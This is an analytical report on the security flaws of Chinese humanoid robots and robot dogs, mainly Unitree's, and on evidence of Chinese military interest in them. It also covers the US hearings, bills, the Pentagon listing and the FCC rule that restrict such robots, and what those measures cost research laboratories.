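Companies also differ in how they treat people who report flaws. Hypershell told the Alias team that it was not accepting outside security research. Two of Unitree's Chinese rivals, AgiBot and UBTech, do invite reports. AgiBot promises in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* to publish an advisory when it releases a fix, while UBTech's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* offers no permanent reward programme. How well the two companies follow these policies would become clear only after researchers had tested their robots as thoroughly as Unitree's.

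In a fair comparison, one team would spend equal time testing a G1, an AgiBot humanoid and an American humanoid, and publish all the results. Until then, the evidence supports calling Unitree's robots insecure, but not less secure than competitors' robots.

### What a robot exposes away from the stage

None of these researchers tested the robots from the gala. Those robots could have leaked little secret information, since the broadcaster was showing the scene to hundreds of millions of people. The main security risk on stage would have been a hijacked robot injuring a child.

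Laboratories have more to lose because a robot there may see unpublished work, hear private conversations and share a network with computers that an intruder could try to reach through the robot. Universities and research institutions are the main customers for Unitree's humanoids, and some of the flaws affect the EDU versions in particular. Laflamme expects one Go2 flaw to remain unfixed in those versions because of what their users need.

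In a shop, strangers can stand within Bluetooth range of a robot all day. It can pick up the faces and voices of customers who have not agreed to its data collection, and a hijacked humanoid could hit one of them.

Police may have the most to protect, because a robot could record a witness, map a station or be turned against officers during an operation. Makris was alarmed that police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing a Go2 that was vulnerable to UniPwn. He told IEEE Spectrum that he had tried to warn them before publication and that they ignored him. Even telemetry without sound or pictures could matter to police, because CIIRC points out that movement data collected over a long period can reveal how people use a robot and roughly how a building is laid out.

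Owners can reduce these risks without waiting for Unitree. Mayoral-Vilches advises connecting the robots only to an isolated Wi-Fi network and switching off Bluetooth. CIIRC recommends a separate network zone with a firewall that blocks any traffic the owner hasn't approved. Keeping the robot offline gives the best protection against leaks, but it cuts off the updates that fix the flaws.

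## Evidence of Chinese military interest in humanoid robots

China's armed forces are studying humanoid robots for combat and have at least tried to buy one, but there is no public evidence that they have put an armed humanoid into service. Most of what outsiders know comes from a Reuters investigation by Eduardo Baptista, published on 7 September 2026. It was based on a review of more than 100 documents, including procurement notices, academic studies, patents, official publications and materials from defence companies.

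Some of these documents are stronger evidence than others. A tender, an institution's invitation for companies to sell it something, is fairly strong evidence of interest because the institution has written a specification and usually set aside money. A research paper may reflect only a few engineers' enthusiasm, and a newspaper commentary does not commit anyone to act. Public records also omit secret projects, so the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, may be further along than Reuters could establish.

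### Competitions, tenders and a plan for urban combat

According to Baptista, military interest in humanoids began to pick up in 2024, when the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the PLA's leading research institution, co-hosted a forum with a session on the subject. In June 2025 NUDT described a university competition as partly a proving ground for humanoids to "move toward the battlefield". One event simulated infiltration behind enemy lines by having robots enter an area, map it and locate targets. In another they checked identities, inspected discipline and patrolled a military base. Finding targets in an area the robot must map itself is much closer to soldiering than a rehearsed sword fight, but Baptista doesn't report how well the robots did.

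The PLA issued a tender for one humanoid robot in May 2025, including installation and technical training. Four months later, a notice with a National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) email address called for a system to give a humanoid better perception and more dexterous hands. Reuters could not find out whether anyone won either tender, or which robots the winners supplied, so the tenders do not show that the PLA bought a G1 or any other humanoid.

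In June 2026 the PLA set aside roughly $300,000 for a project to gather training data for humanoids. It wanted a system that would record data from cameras, radar and motion sensors, note which kinds of ground a robot could cross, and label the results so that software could learn from them, for example by tagging a patch of ground as loose gravel. That money would buy about 22 G1s at the base price, so this is a research project rather than an effort to equip a unit. But it is a sensible project for an army that expects to need robots that work outdoors.

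In August 2025, researchers at NUDT's test centre in Xi'an published the most detailed combat plan. They modelled soldiers and six "combat robots", which could be humanoids, robot dogs or unmanned vehicles, assaulting an enemy-held building. Two teams would clear it room by room. The researchers expected the equipment to be available in five to ten years. They did not specify what weapons the robots would carry, when they could open fire or what they should do if they met civilians, which would be a serious problem in a block of flats.

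Articles in PLA Daily, the army's official newspaper, are more ambitious. One from July 2025 argued that humanoids could move "from supporting combat toward primary combat" and discussed letting them fire on a living target once a human had verified it. In August 2026, two days after the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, the newspaper urged researchers to move new technology faster from laboratories to training grounds for robotic "combatants". The Games included a martial arts contest, according to a photo caption in To Vima, a Greek newspaper. The August article is the closest of these records to a military response to robot kung fu, but the Games also featured boxing, dancing and sprinting.

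Wang Yonghua, a researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences, was more careful. He wrote in November 2025 that humanoids still had unsolved problems in movement, perception and intelligence, and that armies would use them widely only after technical breakthroughs, lower costs and mass production. If all that happened, he wrote, they would "stream onto the battlefield".

Cheung (2025), in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, included "robotic infantry" among the systems the PLA was developing. The records Reuters found support a more modest description, at least for humanoids. They show military institutions running experiments, planning for the 2030s, and making or attempting small purchases.

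### Military and police robots at the Beijing conference

Chinese defence companies are also building their own humanoids. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, says its full-size Fuxi can stand guard, patrol and carry out reconnaissance in all weather. An operator can control it remotely, which avoids the difficulty of making a robot decide for itself under fire, but it then depends on a radio link that an enemy would try to jam.

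The state aircraft maker AVIC showed another humanoid, Fengxing-001, at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026. Staff told People's Daily Online (*Chinese firms showcase robots' potential in aviation, security and military applications*, 2026) that two or three of these robots could load a missile onto an aircraft, a job that normally takes four to six people. According to AVIC, each robot can handle up to 15 kilograms. Three could therefore manage 45 kilograms, but even a light air-to-air missile such as the American Sidewinder weighs about 85 kilograms, so they would need lifting equipment. Fengxing-001 jogs at three kilometres an hour, which is slower than most people walk, while the gala robots ran at up to 14 kilometres an hour.

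AVIC is also testing the robot as a pilot for old aircraft. Staff said putting a legless version in the cockpit would cost a tenth as much as rebuilding the aircraft to fly unmanned. So far the robot has completed trials only in a simulator.

Several exhibitors at the conference showed robots for police and security work. NEXWISE demonstrated a robot dog with an electromagnetic launcher that fires a net over a suspect from five to ten metres away. According to the company, the dog identifies the person, someone controls the launcher remotely and officers make the arrest. A likely mistake is that the dog identifies the wrong person and the operator trusts it. The state companies Norinco and China Electronics Technology Group showed security robots and robot dogs that can patrol power plants and other large sites.

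Some police robots are already on the streets. People's Daily Online's *From the stage to the shop floor* (2026) describes a conference booth with live video of robots in several Chinese cities, including one in traffic-police uniform at an intersection and another on patrol.

Reports of riot-control humanoids at the conference have weaker support. The claim appears in OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing*, another AI-written database entry. To explain the danger, the entry describes a robot shop assistant that reacted aggressively to a push, which seems to belong to a different story. Companies may well have shown riot-control humanoids, but this entry is poor evidence that they did.

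### Unitree's robot dogs in Chinese exercises

There is much better evidence that Chinese soldiers have trained with Unitree's robot dogs. Michael Martina, also of Reuters, reported in August 2026 that Chinese state television had shown Go2s alongside troops and a modified B1 firing a rifle on its back. Kharon, an American company that researches sanctions and security risks, had described several such cases in July 2025. *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* (Younten, 2026) documented others near China's border with India. Udinmwen (2026) reported the most recent case, from Mongolia, in *China’s newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads*.

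| Date | Setting | Unitree model | Role | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Joint exercise with Cambodia | B1 | Took part in a simulated urban assault | Kharon |
| January 2025 | Exercise in Xinjiang | Go2 or B1 | Carried supplies | Younten |
| March 2025 | Mountain drill in southern Xinjiang | Go2 | Supply and reconnaissance | Younten |
| April 2025 | PLA propaganda video | Go2 | Fired a rifle at a target | Kharon |
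| July 2025 | Training exercise at a Chongqing college | Two dogs | One carried a rifle, the other fired a rocket | Kharon |
| Mid-2026 | Joint drills in Mongolia | AS2-W | Appeared in an armed version | Udinmwen |

None of these robots is a humanoid. The footage is also selective, because the army and state broadcasters decide what to film and release. Younten concludes that robot dogs are now standard across the forces facing India, but acknowledges that his primary sources are all state media and official accounts, and that many ordinary units lack the skill and confidence to use autonomous systems. *China's War Wolves* (Singleton, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) insists that the dogs "are not propaganda props". The army is probably serious about them, since it has tried them in supply, scouting and combat roles over several years. But the videos don't show how many the army has or how often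 they break down.

Many of the armed robot dogs in Chinese exercises come from manufacturers other than Unitree. In the March 2025 drill, for instance, the Go2s mostly carried supplies and scouted, while the Robot Wolf carried the weapons.

### Did Unitree sell them to the army?

Unitree has said that it does not sell to China's military. In October 2022 it joined Boston Dynamics and four other companies in a public pledge not to weaponise their robots or help others do so. In August 2025 it responded to the footage by describing itself as a civilian company and saying that third parties had made the military modifications (Sun, 2026, *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*).

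The footage does not disprove this. A manufacturer with a military contract knows its customer and may adapt the product, train the soldiers and supply spare parts. But a reseller can pass on a robot without telling the manufacturer who will use it, and a Go2 costs only about $1,600, so an army unit could buy one without such a contract. Kharon searched procurement records from 2018 to May 2025 and found it unclear how the PLA had acquired the robot dogs.

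American forces have used Unitree's robot dogs too. In September 2023 the US Army got a waiver from rules favouring American products so it could buy two Go2s, though Reuters couldn't establish whether it bought them. That autumn, US Marines fitted a rocket launcher to a Go1. A military's use of Unitree robots is therefore weak evidence that the company is arming it.

Unitree's sales to universities are harder to reconcile with its pledge. Kharon found that at least eight of its university customers held licences for classified defence research or manufacturing, and that at least five were on American or Canadian export control lists. North University of China stated in December 2022, two months after the pledge, that its purchase was for "weapon science and technology". The phrase is also the name of an academic discipline in China, so it may only identify the department. But the signatories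 had promised to review customers' intentions "when possible", and Unitree should have asked about an order from a university known for weapons research.

The largest of these sales to include humanoids was to Tongji University in Shanghai, which has bid for PLA contracts. In March 2025 it bought $1.15 million worth of Unitree products, including ten humanoids, and said the purchase was for research and student training. This is plausible, since universities all over the world buy the same robots. The university could still pass its results, or the robots themselves, to the army. Kharon showed that such a route exists but did not trace any robot from a university to the army.

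Singleton (2026) writes that the PLA buys directly from well-known robot brands, including Unitree, which contradicts the company's denial. RUSI, a British defence institute, also counts Unitree among the army's suppliers, and cites Sun's analysis of how incentives, certificates and procurement platforms turn commercial companies into such suppliers. The Pentagon listed Unitree as a Chinese military company in June 2026. But a direct sale would leave a contract, delivery record or payment, and neither Kharon nor Reuters reported finding one. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study of PLA contracts for AI, found that 11 of the 15 organisations that won the most contracts were state-owned companies or defence research institutes. A state-owned company like Norinco therefore seems a more likely supplier of a combat humanoid than Unitree.

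Unitree did not answer questions from Kharon or Reuters, and its silence is hard to interpret. Austin Wang, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Kharon that Chinese rules introduced in March 2025 would prevent the company from disclosing what it knew about the PLA's use of its robots. The rules also make its denials less reassuring, because it might not be free to admit a sale. State television has shown armed Unitree robot dogs for two years, so the company must know that soldiers use its products, but the evidence does not establish that it supplied them.

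### Would kung fu skills help in combat?

A robot that stays upright when shoved, climbs over furniture and gets up after a fall would be more useful in a damaged building than one that can't. Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, told Baptista that humanoids with better balance, perception and endurance could be useful in buildings, tunnels and ships, where two hands and two feet allow a robot to move, climb and handle objects.

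The martial arts in *WuBOT* are mostly irrelevant to combat, where a robot meant to kill would carry a gun, and a backflip would waste power and make it easier to notice. Soldiers would need the robot to enter an unfamiliar room, tell an armed enemy from a frightened resident and recognise an attempt to surrender, none of which the performance tested. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that autonomous weapons may struggle to recognise surrender because it depends on context and intent.

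Reliability is another obstacle. Aaron Johnson, a professor of mechanical engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told Baptista that battlefields challenge robots in unpredictable ways. The gala robots became dependable on one stage after three months of rehearsal, and an army could not rehearse them this way inside a building it was about to attack.

Batteries would limit what a humanoid could do even if it worked perfectly. The standard H2's three-hour battery life might be enough for a short raid but not for a night of guard duty, and armour and weapons would shorten it. Robot dogs have a similar limit. Janes, a defence publisher, reported that the smaller of the two dogs the PLA took to Cambodia lasted two to four hours.

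Chou said that robots with four legs, wheels or tracks would generally be cheaper than humanoids for reconnaissance and supply, and easier to deploy in large numbers. Small attack drones of the kind common in Ukraine cost a few hundred dollars each, so an army could buy dozens for the price of a basic G1. But a drone cannot open a door or carry a wounded soldier downstairs, so humanoids might eventually be useful indoors. Malcolm Davis, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, does not consider them practical battlefield systems now but thinks they could be in five to ten years, the same range as in the NUDT study.

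Dennis Hong, a roboticist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Baptista that a robot can be expendable if losing it saves a human life. This is the main reason armies keep trying to use humanoid robots, and it applies equally to searching for bombs and storming a building.

### American and South Korean projects

The US Army also wants humanoid soldiers, but coverage that treats the gala robots as future Chinese soldiers seldom mentions this. In 2025 the Army launched a competition called xTechHumanoid for "militarized humanoid capabilities". The possible roles included reconnaissance, clearing obstacles, handling hazardous materials, and attack and defence in cities, much the same as those in the Chinese documents.

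The competition drew 103 proposals. Nine of the ten finalists demonstrated their technology at a Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, on 9 and 10 September 2026, according to *美國陸軍機器人競賽評選贏家 推進人形科技軍事探索* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. According to *Військові США обрали найкращих бойових роботів-гуманоїдів* (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, only one of the five winners, the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, presented a humanoid. The robot has ballistic protection and joints that withstand impacts, and combines AI with human control. Two other winners make power systems, one makes touch sensors for robot fingertips, and one writes software that turns commanders' intentions into robot actions.

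Terrill (2026), in *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*, observed that the military is "still a long way off from mass-producing Terminators". Two of the five awards went to power systems, so the US Army seems to regard energy as a central problem. The organisers plan to work on it next.

Prizes were small, at up to $75,000 for a complete humanoid and $30,000 for a component, according to the U.S. Army's *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*. Winners could also compete for follow-on contracts from a pool of up to $1.25 million, about four times the budget of the PLA's data-labelling project. Neither figure covers a whole national programme, so the comparison does not show that the United States is spending more overall. China's advantage is that its companies already make humanoids by the thousand, so its army would have far more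 machines to choose from if the technology became useful.

South Korea has held talks about military robots with Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics. In 2024, the South Korean arms company LIG Defense & Aerospace paid $240 million for 60 percent of Ghost Robotics, the American maker of the Vision 60 robot dog. Martina reported that Ghost had shipped about 1,000 Vision 60s, mostly to military and government customers, starting with the command that oversees the Navy SEALs. No one has yet shown that Unitree has as large a military business in walking robots as Ghost.

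## Testimony and legal measures in the United States

On 17 March 2026, a month after the gala, the cybersecurity subcommittee of the House Homeland Security Committee held a hearing on the risks of Chinese AI and robots. The hearing's title named Unitree and the AI developer DeepSeek. Max Fenkell, head of policy at the American company Scale AI, said the kung fu video had gone viral because viewers compared it with the previous year's act, in which the same robots "could barely shuffle through a dance routine". "This year, they're doing karate," he said, according to The Star's *US sounds alarm over China's humanoid robots amid security concerns*.

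Fenkell made a minor error about the martial art and a more important one about the robots. The robot error matters because he used the comparison to show how fast the competition is moving, but part of the change he described came from using a different machine.

### The witnesses and what they wanted

Three of the four witnesses represented companies or an industry that could gain from action against Chinese robot makers.

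| Witness | Organisation | Interest in the outcome | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Fenkell | Scale AI | Sells training data for AI | A security study of Chinese robotics data, more federal AI projects |
| Matthew Malchano | Boston Dynamics | Competes with Unitree | A government security evaluation of foreign robots, a national robotics commission |
| Michael Robbins | AUVSI, a trade association | Represents robot and drone makers, including Boston Dynamics | A ban on federal purchases, a national strategy, limits on Chinese lidar |
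| Rush Doshi | Council on Foreign Relations and Georgetown University | No robotics business to represent | Bans in federal purchasing and critical infrastructure, an inventory of Chinese robots, tighter chip controls |

In his written statement, Fenkell (2026) focused on training data and did not mention the gala. He said China owns roughly 90 percent of the commercial robotics data industry and produces the data at 60 percent lower cost than American companies can. Both figures are Scale's internal estimates, and he did not explain how the company reached them. Scale would probably sell more of its own data if Congress became alarmed about Chinese data. Fenkell also warned that Chinese data could bring backdoors into American systems, but he cited an article about a flaw in a DJI robot vacuum, which is not evidence about training data.

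The gala is also an odd example for Scale's argument. Fenkell wrote that robots need thousands of hours of real-world data before they can learn. That may be true of robots that sort parcels or fold clothes, but Unitree did much of the training for its kung fu routine in simulation.

Only Malchano, a vice president at Boston Dynamics, mentioned the gala in writing. He counted 49 Unitree humanoids, about twice the 24 G1s that Unitree's founder reported, and said the company had shown "a high degree of confidence" in placing fast robots next to children. His best evidence was his report that Boston Dynamics had lost the American research market to cheaper Chinese brands, particularly Unitree, in the previous 12 to 18 months. Its robot dog, Spot, had dominated that market from 2020 to 2022, he wrote. He gave no sales figures, but a company usually knows which rival is taking its customers. He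 also named five American police and public safety agencies that had recently adopted Chinese robot dogs.

Malchano was less convincing when he wrote that Chinese companies sell at prices that only government support makes possible, and sometimes below cost. He showed that Unitree holds an official "little giant" designation, which makes it eligible for grants and tax cuts, but he did not show how much it received. Unitree's high margins on humanoids suggest that it is not selling them at a loss.

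He made two requests, neither of which would stop anyone from buying a G1. He wanted the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to evaluate robots from adversary countries, because the existing findings came from one-off private studies. He also wanted Congress to pass a bill creating a national robotics commission. When a member asked what a hijacked robot could do, he compared it to letting a hostile person into the building, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

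Robbins, the head of AUVSI, made the broadest accusation, writing that Chinese companies "can be, and are, compelled" to act as instruments of the Communist Party. China's intelligence law does oblige companies to assist the state, but Robbins cited the laws and general official guidance, not a case of a robot maker handing over data. He also described Chinese-made lidar sensors at JFK Airport and Penn Station in New York. Their presence shows how easily such equipment reaches sensitive places, but he did not report that the sensors had leaked anything.

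Doshi, a former National Security Council official, relied on the same published findings about Unitree's robots but added a better reason to fear sabotage. American agencies and their allies had concluded that Chinese state hackers were positioning themselves inside American infrastructure networks to disrupt them in a crisis. Doshi did not say that the hackers had got in through Chinese robots, but the agencies' conclusion makes it more plausible that Beijing would use a robot in a power station for sabotage if it could.

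He also argued that every Unitree robot in an American warehouse funds research with military uses and supplies data that improves the next model. He is right about the funding, though the amounts are small. His claim about data needs more support, because most Unitree humanoids go to universities and laboratories, and nobody has shown that a G1 sends Unitree the kind of video that would help train later models.

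### The Select Committee's letter of May 2025

Much of the case made at the hearing was already familiar. In May 2025, weeks after Axios reported the hidden remote-access service in Unitree's Go1 robot dog, every member of the House Select Committee on China signed a letter to the Trump administration about the company. The committee mentions the letter in *Moolenaar, Obernolte, McClellan Introduce Legislation to Ban Dangerous Chinese Robots*.

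The letter asked the administration to put Unitree on three lists, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list, restricts the Pentagon's own contracts. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what American companies may sell to the foreign companies on it. The Covered List, kept by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), blocks new devices from the American market.

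By the end of July 2026, the administration had fulfilled the letter's request on the Pentagon's list and gone beyond its request on the FCC's. Unlike those listings, an Entity List designation could cut Unitree off from the Nvidia software and chips it depends on.

### Bans on federal purchasing

Nine days after the March hearing, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, planned to introduce a bill to keep Chinese robots out of the federal government, Nellis reported for Reuters. Elise Stefanik, a Republican, sponsored a House version. Schumer cited privacy, security and the protection of American industry as reasons, according to Cotton's office.

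The U.S. Senate's draft *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* would ban federal agencies from buying ground robots, including humanoids, robot dogs and wheeled robots, made by companies based in or controlled by China and other adversary countries. After a year, agencies would also have to stop operating the ones they already own, and could not avoid the ban by hiring a contractor that uses them.

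The bill's most important clause for universities barred anyone from using federal grant money to buy such a robot or "in connection with the operation" of one, starting one year after enactment. A laboratory that had bought a G1 with its own money could keep it, but might not be able to use it in a federally funded experiment.

The departments of Defense, Homeland Security, State and Justice could claim exemptions. They could buy a Chinese robot for research, testing or counter-terrorism if the purchase was in the national interest. They could also use one modified so that it no longer exchanged data with its maker and posed no security risk. A university with a National Science Foundation grant would have neither option, because the foundation is not one of the four exempted agencies.

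The defence bill for fiscal year 2027 that the House approved on 22 July also includes a narrower purchasing ban, which would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). The provision is called the GUARD Act, a short name it shares with a different bill about Chinese robots, which was the subject of a House subcommittee hearing the same day.

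### The GUARD Act

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the Select Committee on China, introduced the other GUARD Act on 3 June with one Republican and one Democratic co-sponsor. It concerns the whole American market, not just government purchases.

The *GUARD Act of 2026*, a U.S. House bill, would give a national security agency one year to decide whether humanoids and robot dogs from countries such as China pose an unacceptable risk. If the agency found that they did, the FCC would have 30 days to add them to its Covered List. If the agency missed the deadline, the FCC would have to list them all. If the agency cleared a robot, every other national security agency would have to review that decision within 180 days.

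The committee's press release announced a bill to "ban" Chinese robots, although the bill's text orders a review that could clear some of them. The procedure makes a ban much more likely, because one would take effect if the agency did nothing.

The bill covers only machines that move on two or four limbs, so a humanoid on wheels would not be covered. It also applies to software designed to control the robots and to companies that have a technology-sharing or licensing agreement with a Chinese firm. Read literally, the bill could include Nvidia if its partnership with Unitree involves such an agreement, though the sponsors probably did not intend this. Allied countries are exempt.

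Boston Dynamics testified again on 30 June, before a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee that was considering proposals on American competitiveness. The company's chief lawyer, Fiorillo (2026), repeated Malchano's sentence about the gala almost word for word, including the figure of 49 robots. The two written mentions of the gala at these hearings therefore both came from Boston Dynamics.

Fiorillo asked for "targeted restrictions" on risky foreign robots but did not name the GUARD Act. He spent more time on measures that would help his company sell its own robots, including tax credits and early purchases by federal agencies. His one new example of a Chinese foothold came from a news report that a data centre in Michigan planned to deploy 142 Chinese humanoids. He also suggested that a compromised inspection robot could misreport the temperature of a critical part, a form of sabotage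 that would be hard to notice.

On 22 July another subcommittee of the same committee considered the GUARD Act. IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026) reported that members of both parties wanted to act before Chinese robots became common in American infrastructure. Moolenaar said the bill would "ban Chinese robots from our nation's homes, factories, and fields", according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Legislative Hearing Spotlights Moolenaar's Bill Banning Dangerous Robots* (2026).

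Robbins (2026) made the best argument for acting early, which is that restricting a technology costs more as more machines come into use. He cited the example of drones. By late 2025, the Chinese company DJI had made 96 percent of the drones that federally funded researchers detected in American airspace. Police forces and businesses depended on them, so restrictions were expensive. Robbins argued that the number of Chinese humanoids in the United States is still small, but he could not give a figure because no American trade category separates humanoids from other robots.

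This is a good argument about timing, but it assumes that a restriction will eventually be necessary. Robbins's description of Chinese prices as below cost is less convincing, because he also noted that Unitree had reportedly kept "strong margins" while its prices fell.

### The Pentagon's list

On 8 June 2026, five days after Moolenaar introduced his bill, the Pentagon added Unitree to its 1260H list of Chinese military companies. The update added 65 entities and removed ten, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List of Chinese* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military* (2026) gives the total as 188 companies. The other additions included the online retailer Alibaba and the car maker BYD.

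The listing has limited immediate effects. It bars the Pentagon from awarding direct contracts to the company and, from June 2027, from buying its products through other suppliers, but it does not impose sanctions or stop private investment (B2B News, 2026). An American university or shop could still buy a G1. The first restrictions were due to start on 30 June 2026, according to Kharon.

The listing also does not establish whether Unitree has sold robots to the Chinese army. Kharon describes the listed companies as ones that the Pentagon considers supporters of China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which directs civilian technology towards military use. A company can fit that description without having sold robots to the army.

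### The FCC's July rule

On 28 July, six days after the GUARD Act hearing, the FCC added all foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to the Covered List unless the Pentagon exempts them (FCC, 2026). The FCC cannot make such a decision by itself. A group of national security agencies convened by the White House had sent it a formal determination the day before, which warned that outsiders could take control of the robots remotely or use them to watch Americans.

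A device on the list cannot get the FCC authorisation that most electronics need before anyone may import, market or sell them in the United States. The rule applies only to new models. According to the fact sheet that the FCC (2026) issued with the notice, owners may keep using their robots, and shops may keep importing and selling models that the FCC has already authorised. The rule also does not stop the federal government from buying and using foreign robots, which the American Security Robotics Act would forbid.

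Unitree's existing models can therefore stay on the market if they already had authorisation. A new model, such as the H2-X that Unitree presented in October, would need an exemption from the Pentagon. Unitree seems unlikely to get one, since the Pentagon had named it a Chinese military company seven weeks before the rule.

The rule is wider than the GUARD Act because it includes mobile robots on wheels, as Pillsbury explains, and applies to every foreign country. It excludes industrial arms, stationary robots and robots weighing less than 4.4 pounds (two kilograms), according to Humanoid Guide's *FCC humanoid robot ban blocks future foreign made models*. According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), most people understand China to be the target, but a German or South Korean company has to apply for an exemption too. Robbins had told Congress at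 the July hearing that the drone restrictions needlessly hit allied manufacturers, and suggested that the law protect allies from any future robot listing, however it came about.

In March, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the South China Morning Post that he did not expect major policy changes soon. He thought the administration was overstretched and that the midterm elections would push the subject aside. The FCC acted four months later. Chan was more accurate in expecting Congress to move slowly. He may have underestimated how easily the administration could act without a vote. It had already used the same procedure against foreign drones in December 2025, and did so again for internet routers within a week of the March hearing.

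| Measure | What it restricts | Effect on robots already in use | Last confirmed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Security Robotics Act | Federal agencies buying or using Chinese ground robots, and anyone doing so with federal money | Agencies must stop using theirs after a year | Sponsors presented it in March 2026 |
| GUARD Act (H.R. 9129) | New Chinese humanoids and robot dogs, after a security review | None under current FCC rules | Subcommittee hearing on 22 July 2026 |
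| GUARD Act in the defence bill | Pentagon purchases of humanoids from adversary countries | It concerns new purchases | The House passed it on 22 July 2026 |
| Pentagon list | Pentagon contracts with Unitree, and indirect purchases from June 2027 | None for private owners | Published on 8 June 2026 |
| FCC rule | New models of foreign mobile robots | None, and authorised models stay on sale | Announced on 28 July 2026 |

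It is unclear whether any of the three bills had advanced further by December 2026. PolicyRisk's *GUARD Act of 2026*, an entry on a website that tracks legislation, lists Moolenaar's bill as still in committee but gives no date.

The FCC's action has made that bill less urgent, since new Chinese humanoids are already on the Covered List. The bill would still write the policy into law, which would be harder for a later administration to reverse than an agency determination.

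### Did the gala influence any of this?

Most of the American measures were under way before the performance in February 2026, so it could have affected those only by changing their direction.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Researchers report the remote-access service in Unitree's Go1 |
| May 2025 | The Select Committee asks for Unitree to go on three lists |
| Before the gala | The House version of the fiscal 2026 defence bill includes a ban on federal purchases of Chinese ground robots |
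| December 2025 | The FCC puts foreign drones on the Covered List |
| By 13 February 2026 | The Pentagon posts a list that includes Unitree, then withdraws it |
| 16 February 2026 | The gala |
| 17 March 2026 | Fenkell cites the gala in the House |
| 26 March to 28 July 2026 | The two new bills, the Pentagon's final list and the FCC rule |

The report that Malchano cited on the withdrawn Pentagon list is dated 13 February, three days before the show. Officials had evidently already decided that Unitree belonged on the list, so they cannot have been reacting to the performance. The Pentagon did not explain why it withdrew the list.

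Robbins told the March hearing that AUVSI had supported a purchasing ban in the previous year's defence bill, and urged Congress to try again. A defence law for fiscal year 2025 gave security agencies a year to review Chinese drones, with automatic listing if they failed to decide. Moolenaar's GUARD Act follows that model and applies nearly the same procedure to robots.

None of the official texts mentions the gala. The two bills do not name Unitree, and neither do the FCC's notice and fact sheet, including the passages they quote from the security determination. The texts are about data, networks, supply chains and who controls the manufacturer, not robots' acrobatic ability. In the same notice, the FCC also listed foreign power inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, for much the same reasons.

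Even the committee that heard Fenkell's remark seems to have given it little weight. Its summary of the hearing quotes him on censorship by DeepSeek but does not mention the gala.

The show could have had an effect that does not appear in the texts. It gave members of Congress a vivid picture of a company that many of them had probably never seen at work, and it may have helped sponsors find support or brought a bill forward by a few weeks. Internal emails or interviews with the staff who drafted the bills could show whether it did. The public record supports a smaller role for the gala, as an illustration of the case that Unitree's critics had been making since the spring of 2025.

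### What the restrictions would cost laboratories

American researchers have the most to lose from measures against Chinese robots. Even the witnesses who wanted action said that Chinese robots had taken over much of the research market. The main reason is price. A laboratory with $100,000 could buy seven basic G1s but not one Atlas. A group that wants several robots to test how they work together, or expects to break a few, has little choice but to buy Chinese ones.

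Replacing the G1 would also make some research harder to check. Much of the published work on motion tracking uses that robot, and a laboratory with a different machine could not repeat the experiments exactly. Security research could suffer too, because the Senate bill's exemption for cybersecurity research covers only the four departments. Independent researchers were able to find the flaws in Unitree's robots because they could afford to buy the machines.

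Robbins conceded that trusted robots may cost more at first, but expected the difference to shrink as American manufacturers sell more of them. That may happen, but a doctoral student who needs a robot this year cannot wait for it. Robbins's concern about universities was that students will later want to buy the robots they trained on. This is a sensible commercial worry, and subsidizing American robots in laboratories would address it without taking away the G1.

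The existing FCC rule does not affect laboratories for now because it leaves current models on sale. The Senate bill's clause on federal grants would affect laboratories much more, although the bill has attracted less attention than the FCC rule.

### Security or protectionism?

The measures would protect American companies from a cheaper rival, and their supporters say so openly. Moolenaar warned of backdoors and, in the same statement, accused Chinese robot makers of "flooding the market with artificially cheap products", according to Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports*. Robbins told the July hearing that Agility Robotics, an American humanoid maker preparing to go public, had called the GUARD Act "an important market signal".

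Robbins rejected the charge of protectionism. He argued that restrictions restore fair competition because American companies answer to private investors, while Chinese companies can draw on state funds, state banks and state customers. But this is a trade argument, and it would justify a tariff at least as well as a security ban.

His better argument, about security, was that no audit or software update can change the country whose laws a manufacturer must obey. A robot receives updates throughout its life, so a G1 that passed every test today could become dangerous if Beijing ordered Unitree to change its software. This is a good reason to keep the robots out of power stations and military bases, but it is less persuasive for a laboratory that keeps its robot on an isolated network.

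Unitree has responded to part of the criticism by blaming third parties for the armed robot dogs in Chinese military footage. That response does not address the legal argument, and probably no statement could, because Doshi and Robbins both say Chinese law would forbid the company to disclose any cooperation with the intelligence services. Independent inspections and robots that work fully offline would reassure customers more than a denial.

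A fair test of the protectionism charge is how well each measure addresses the security risk. The Senate bill does this fairly well where it covers robots inside government buildings. The FCC rule does it less well, because it lets shops keep selling authorised Chinese models whose flaws researchers have already published, while a new and possibly safer German robot needs the Pentagon's permission. The rule also requires nothing of American manufacturers, some of whose products have serious flaws. A mandatory security standard for all robots, regardless of origin, would address hacking more directly, though it would not remove the risk of a hostile update.

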